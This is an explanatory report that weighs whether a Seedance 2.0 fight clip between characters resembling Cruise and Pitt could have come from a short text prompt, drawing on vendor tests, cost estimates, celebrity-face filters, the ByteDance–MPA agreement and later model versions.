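No published test appears to meet these conditions. The closest text-only example is the bamboo-forest sword fight in ByteDance's launch post, but its prompt was much longer and ByteDance chose which clip to show. Most of the other evidence comes from companies that sell access to the model, and their fight clips usually start from uploaded pictures.

Kittl, a design platform, ran about 200 prompts through Seedance 2.0 between February and May 2026. It rated the model 5 out of 5 for movement and 4.2 for usable results on the first attempt. It also warned that the model could simplify complex choreography for several people, blur very fast motion and produce out-of-sync sound in action scenes with rapid cuts. Kittl's test categories included dance but not fighting, and many of its published examples started from an uploaded image.

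AtlasCloud's *Seedance 2.0 + GPT Image 2 API Tutorial* has the closest thing to a controlled fight test. AtlasCloud, which sells access to AI models, made two 15-second videos from the same script and the same pictures of an armed character and an alley. For the first, it wrote a detailed prompt describing four hard cuts. In the result, the character walked into the alley, raised a weapon and froze. For the second, it added a 16-panel storyboard and replaced the detailed prompt with a very short one telling Seedance to follow the panels. The second video cut about four times as often, and AtlasCloud thought it looked like a trailer.

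The shorter prompt produced the livelier video because the storyboard contained the instructions. The comparison is a poor measure of what text alone can do, since both videos used reference images and AtlasCloud describes only one result for each method. It also doesn't test a fight between two people, because the character had no opponent.

AtlasCloud then made a duel that sounds much closer to Robinson's. It put two fighters, an industrial setting and ten moves into a single image, which Seedance turned into a rooftop standoff, a grapple and a throw. In another example, *Multi-Shot Fight Scene Generated with Only 3 Reference Images and Simple Prompt*, the "simple" prompt is 77 words long. Someone told only that the clip came from a "simple prompt" would not know that it also used three images.

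The number of shots in the first clip could be a useful clue. AtlasCloud found that Seedance 2.0 normally puts three or four shots into 15 seconds and that no wording would make it produce sixteen. Segmind's *Seedance 2.5 Review* (2026) recommends at least three seconds per shot, even with the newer model, and warns that five cuts in 15 seconds is too many. But Emerson's *Directing in Beats* describes a 15-second coffee advertisement with six shots, and therefore five cuts, made in one run. Emerson gave the model a still picture and exact timings for each shot, which may explain the difference.

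No Film School complained that the first clip had too many edits, but the reviews don't give a count. Four shots would fit very well with a single run from a short prompt, while a dozen would suggest that Robinson used reference material or edited several runs together.

Emerson also found that when a prompt doesn't mention sound, Seedance tends to add Mandarin dialogue over mellow music. Reviewers of the first clip reported haunting music and no speech. Robinson may have asked for that, replaced the soundtrack or got a clip without speech by chance. A tester could run a short fight prompt 20 times without mentioning sound and count how many clips contain speech. Seedance may add speech less often to fights than to Emerson's advertisements and travel film, because narration is common in those genres.

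Longer fights take more planning. *Create Seamless AI Films of ANY Length*, Modern Creator Network's transcript of a tutorial by the YouTube channel Tao Prompts, describes how the channel's creator made a 44-second fight with Seedance 2.0 by generating a storyboard, cutting it into rows of four shots and animating each row as a separate clip. Where two of the clips joined, a woman who had been in a chokehold was suddenly free. The creator fixed this by using the last frame of the earlier clip as the opening frame of the next. Robinson wouldn't have needed this technique for a fight that fits into one run.

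Claims that a clip came from a single prompt were common in February, and the reviewer in TechRadar's *I’ve been watching Seedance 2.0 videos so you don’t have to* suspected that many were "somewhat disingenuous". Christopher Gwinn, a digital creator who works in Hollywood, told the reviewer how he had made a short comedy with Seedance 2.0. He started from one AI-generated image, let the model write most of the dialogue, changed some lines, reran those prompts and edited the results in ordinary software. His comedy was longer and more complicated than Robinson's fight, so it may have needed more work.

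### What the attempts would cost

In mid-2026, the Miami Herald reported that Seedance video with sound cost $9 a minute, citing the testing company Artificial Analysis. At that rate, a 15-second attempt costs $2.25. Jason Zada, who is directing a horror film with Seedance, estimated $5 for 15 seconds in high definition. Robinson may have paid a different price in February, or nothing.

The last column of the table uses ByteDance's own tests, in which about 10 per cent of text-to-video results scored 5 out of 5 for motion. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of that score, the probability of getting at least one such result in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

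| Attempts | Cost at $9 a minute | Cost at Zada's estimate | Chance of at least one top score for motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.25 | $5 | 10% |
| 10 | $22.50 | $50 | 65% |
| 50 | $112.50 | $250 | Over 99% |

Fights may be harder than the average prompt. invideo's *AI Filmmaking*, a guide from a video software company, reports that shots of characters in sustained physical contact need more attempts than any other kind. It recommends budgeting for about four times as much footage as the film requires. One creator's costs in February roughly fit that ratio. TechRadar described a five-and-a-half-minute time-travel film that its maker said cost under $200, and at $9 a minute, the finished footage alone would cost about $50.

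The attempts wouldn't take long either. TechNode reported in February that the model produced a video within 60 seconds, so 50 attempts in a row could take less than an hour. But Kittl found the model rather slow, and a busy service could add a wait.

Fifty failures would make a lucky first attempt by Robinson look unlikely, but they wouldn't prove that the clip was impossible to make from text. A model that succeeds 6 per cent of the time would still fail 50 times in a row in about one test out of 22.

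Even $250 is far less than the normal cost of hiring two stunt performers, a camera crew and a green-screen stage for a day. But Robinson didn't have to pay for a shoot if he used stunt footage that was already on a website, as Peterson suspected, so the difference in cost doesn't make text-to-video the more likely explanation.

### Filters and the studio agreement

Sixth Tone reported that ByteDance was already blocking direct uploads of celebrity faces when it officially launched Seedance 2.0 on 12 February. Four days later, ByteDance promised to "strengthen current safeguards", according to SpaceDaily's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026). The Motion Picture Association still sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter on 20 February, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to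 ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

When ByteDance prepared to release the model internationally through CapCut, its video editor, it blocked the use of any image or video containing a real face, according to The Next Web (2026). Adobe has the same rule. These restrictions would stop someone from testing whether Robinson uploaded photographs of the actors, but they don't affect a text-only test.

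A ban on celebrity names would prevent a tester from reusing the original prompt. WaveSpeedAI's *Seedance 2.0 review issues and alternatives* reports that the model blocks prompts containing such names. WaveSpeedAI had a reason to make the filters sound severe because it was promoting alternatives, but the claim fits ByteDance's promises. According to Adobe's help page, users can still describe human faces in words, but describing Cruise and Pitt without naming them would change the prompt, and the tester would still be copying two men's faces without permission.

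The filters can also be inconsistent. The creator behind Tao Prompts uploaded a picture of an invented bounty hunter to Higgsfield, a service that offers Seedance. Higgsfield rejected the picture, then accepted it on the next try, so one refusal is weak evidence of what a service allows.

In the article that the Miami Herald carried, Zada says Seedance has been asking some major studios for $2 million for "unrestricted special access". The article doesn't explain which restrictions this would remove.

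ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association signed an agreement on 17 August. PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026), citing Variety, describes it as a framework for protecting the studios' intellectual property in Seedance and Seedream, ByteDance's image generator. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) names TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina among the services that offer the models.

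The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* points out that ByteDance and the MPA haven't explained what the safeguards are, so a tester can't look up which prompts the services should refuse. A refusal today also wouldn't show that the model refused the same prompt in February.

It should still be possible to generate a fight between invented characters. ByteDance advertises martial arts scenes in Dreamina's *Create Viral Fight Scenes with Seedance AI Fight Video Generator*, and two invented men in black on a broken rooftop would raise no question of likeness. Even apart from the faces, the result might not match what Robinson's prompt would have produced. If he named Cruise and Pitt, their names could have steered the model towards the kinds of fights they have in their films.

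### Testing with a later version

Seedance 2.5 has been the current version since 31 July. Seedance 3.0 may follow in late December, according to a post by the film-maker Junie Lau, on which TechNode based *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026). ByteDance has not announced a date.

Version 2.5 would be the easiest to test, but it is the wrong version for judging Robinson's claim, which is about 2.0. ByteDance says 2.5 improved motion, skin and the transitions between shots, so a convincing fight from a two-line prompt wouldn't show that 2.0 could have made one in February. Repeated failures would be a bigger problem for his claim, because a newer model should generally do better, though stricter filters or changes in training could also explain them. Segmind found that fast motion still softened the picture in 2.5, so a convincing fight isn't guaranteed.

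A good result from Seedance 2.0 would be more relevant, particularly if the tester could use the February version. It would show that Robinson could have made the fight from text alone, and it would badly weaken Peterson's argument that the camera shake and missed punches had to come from real performers. But it wouldn't disprove his claim that two stuntmen had performed the same choreography.
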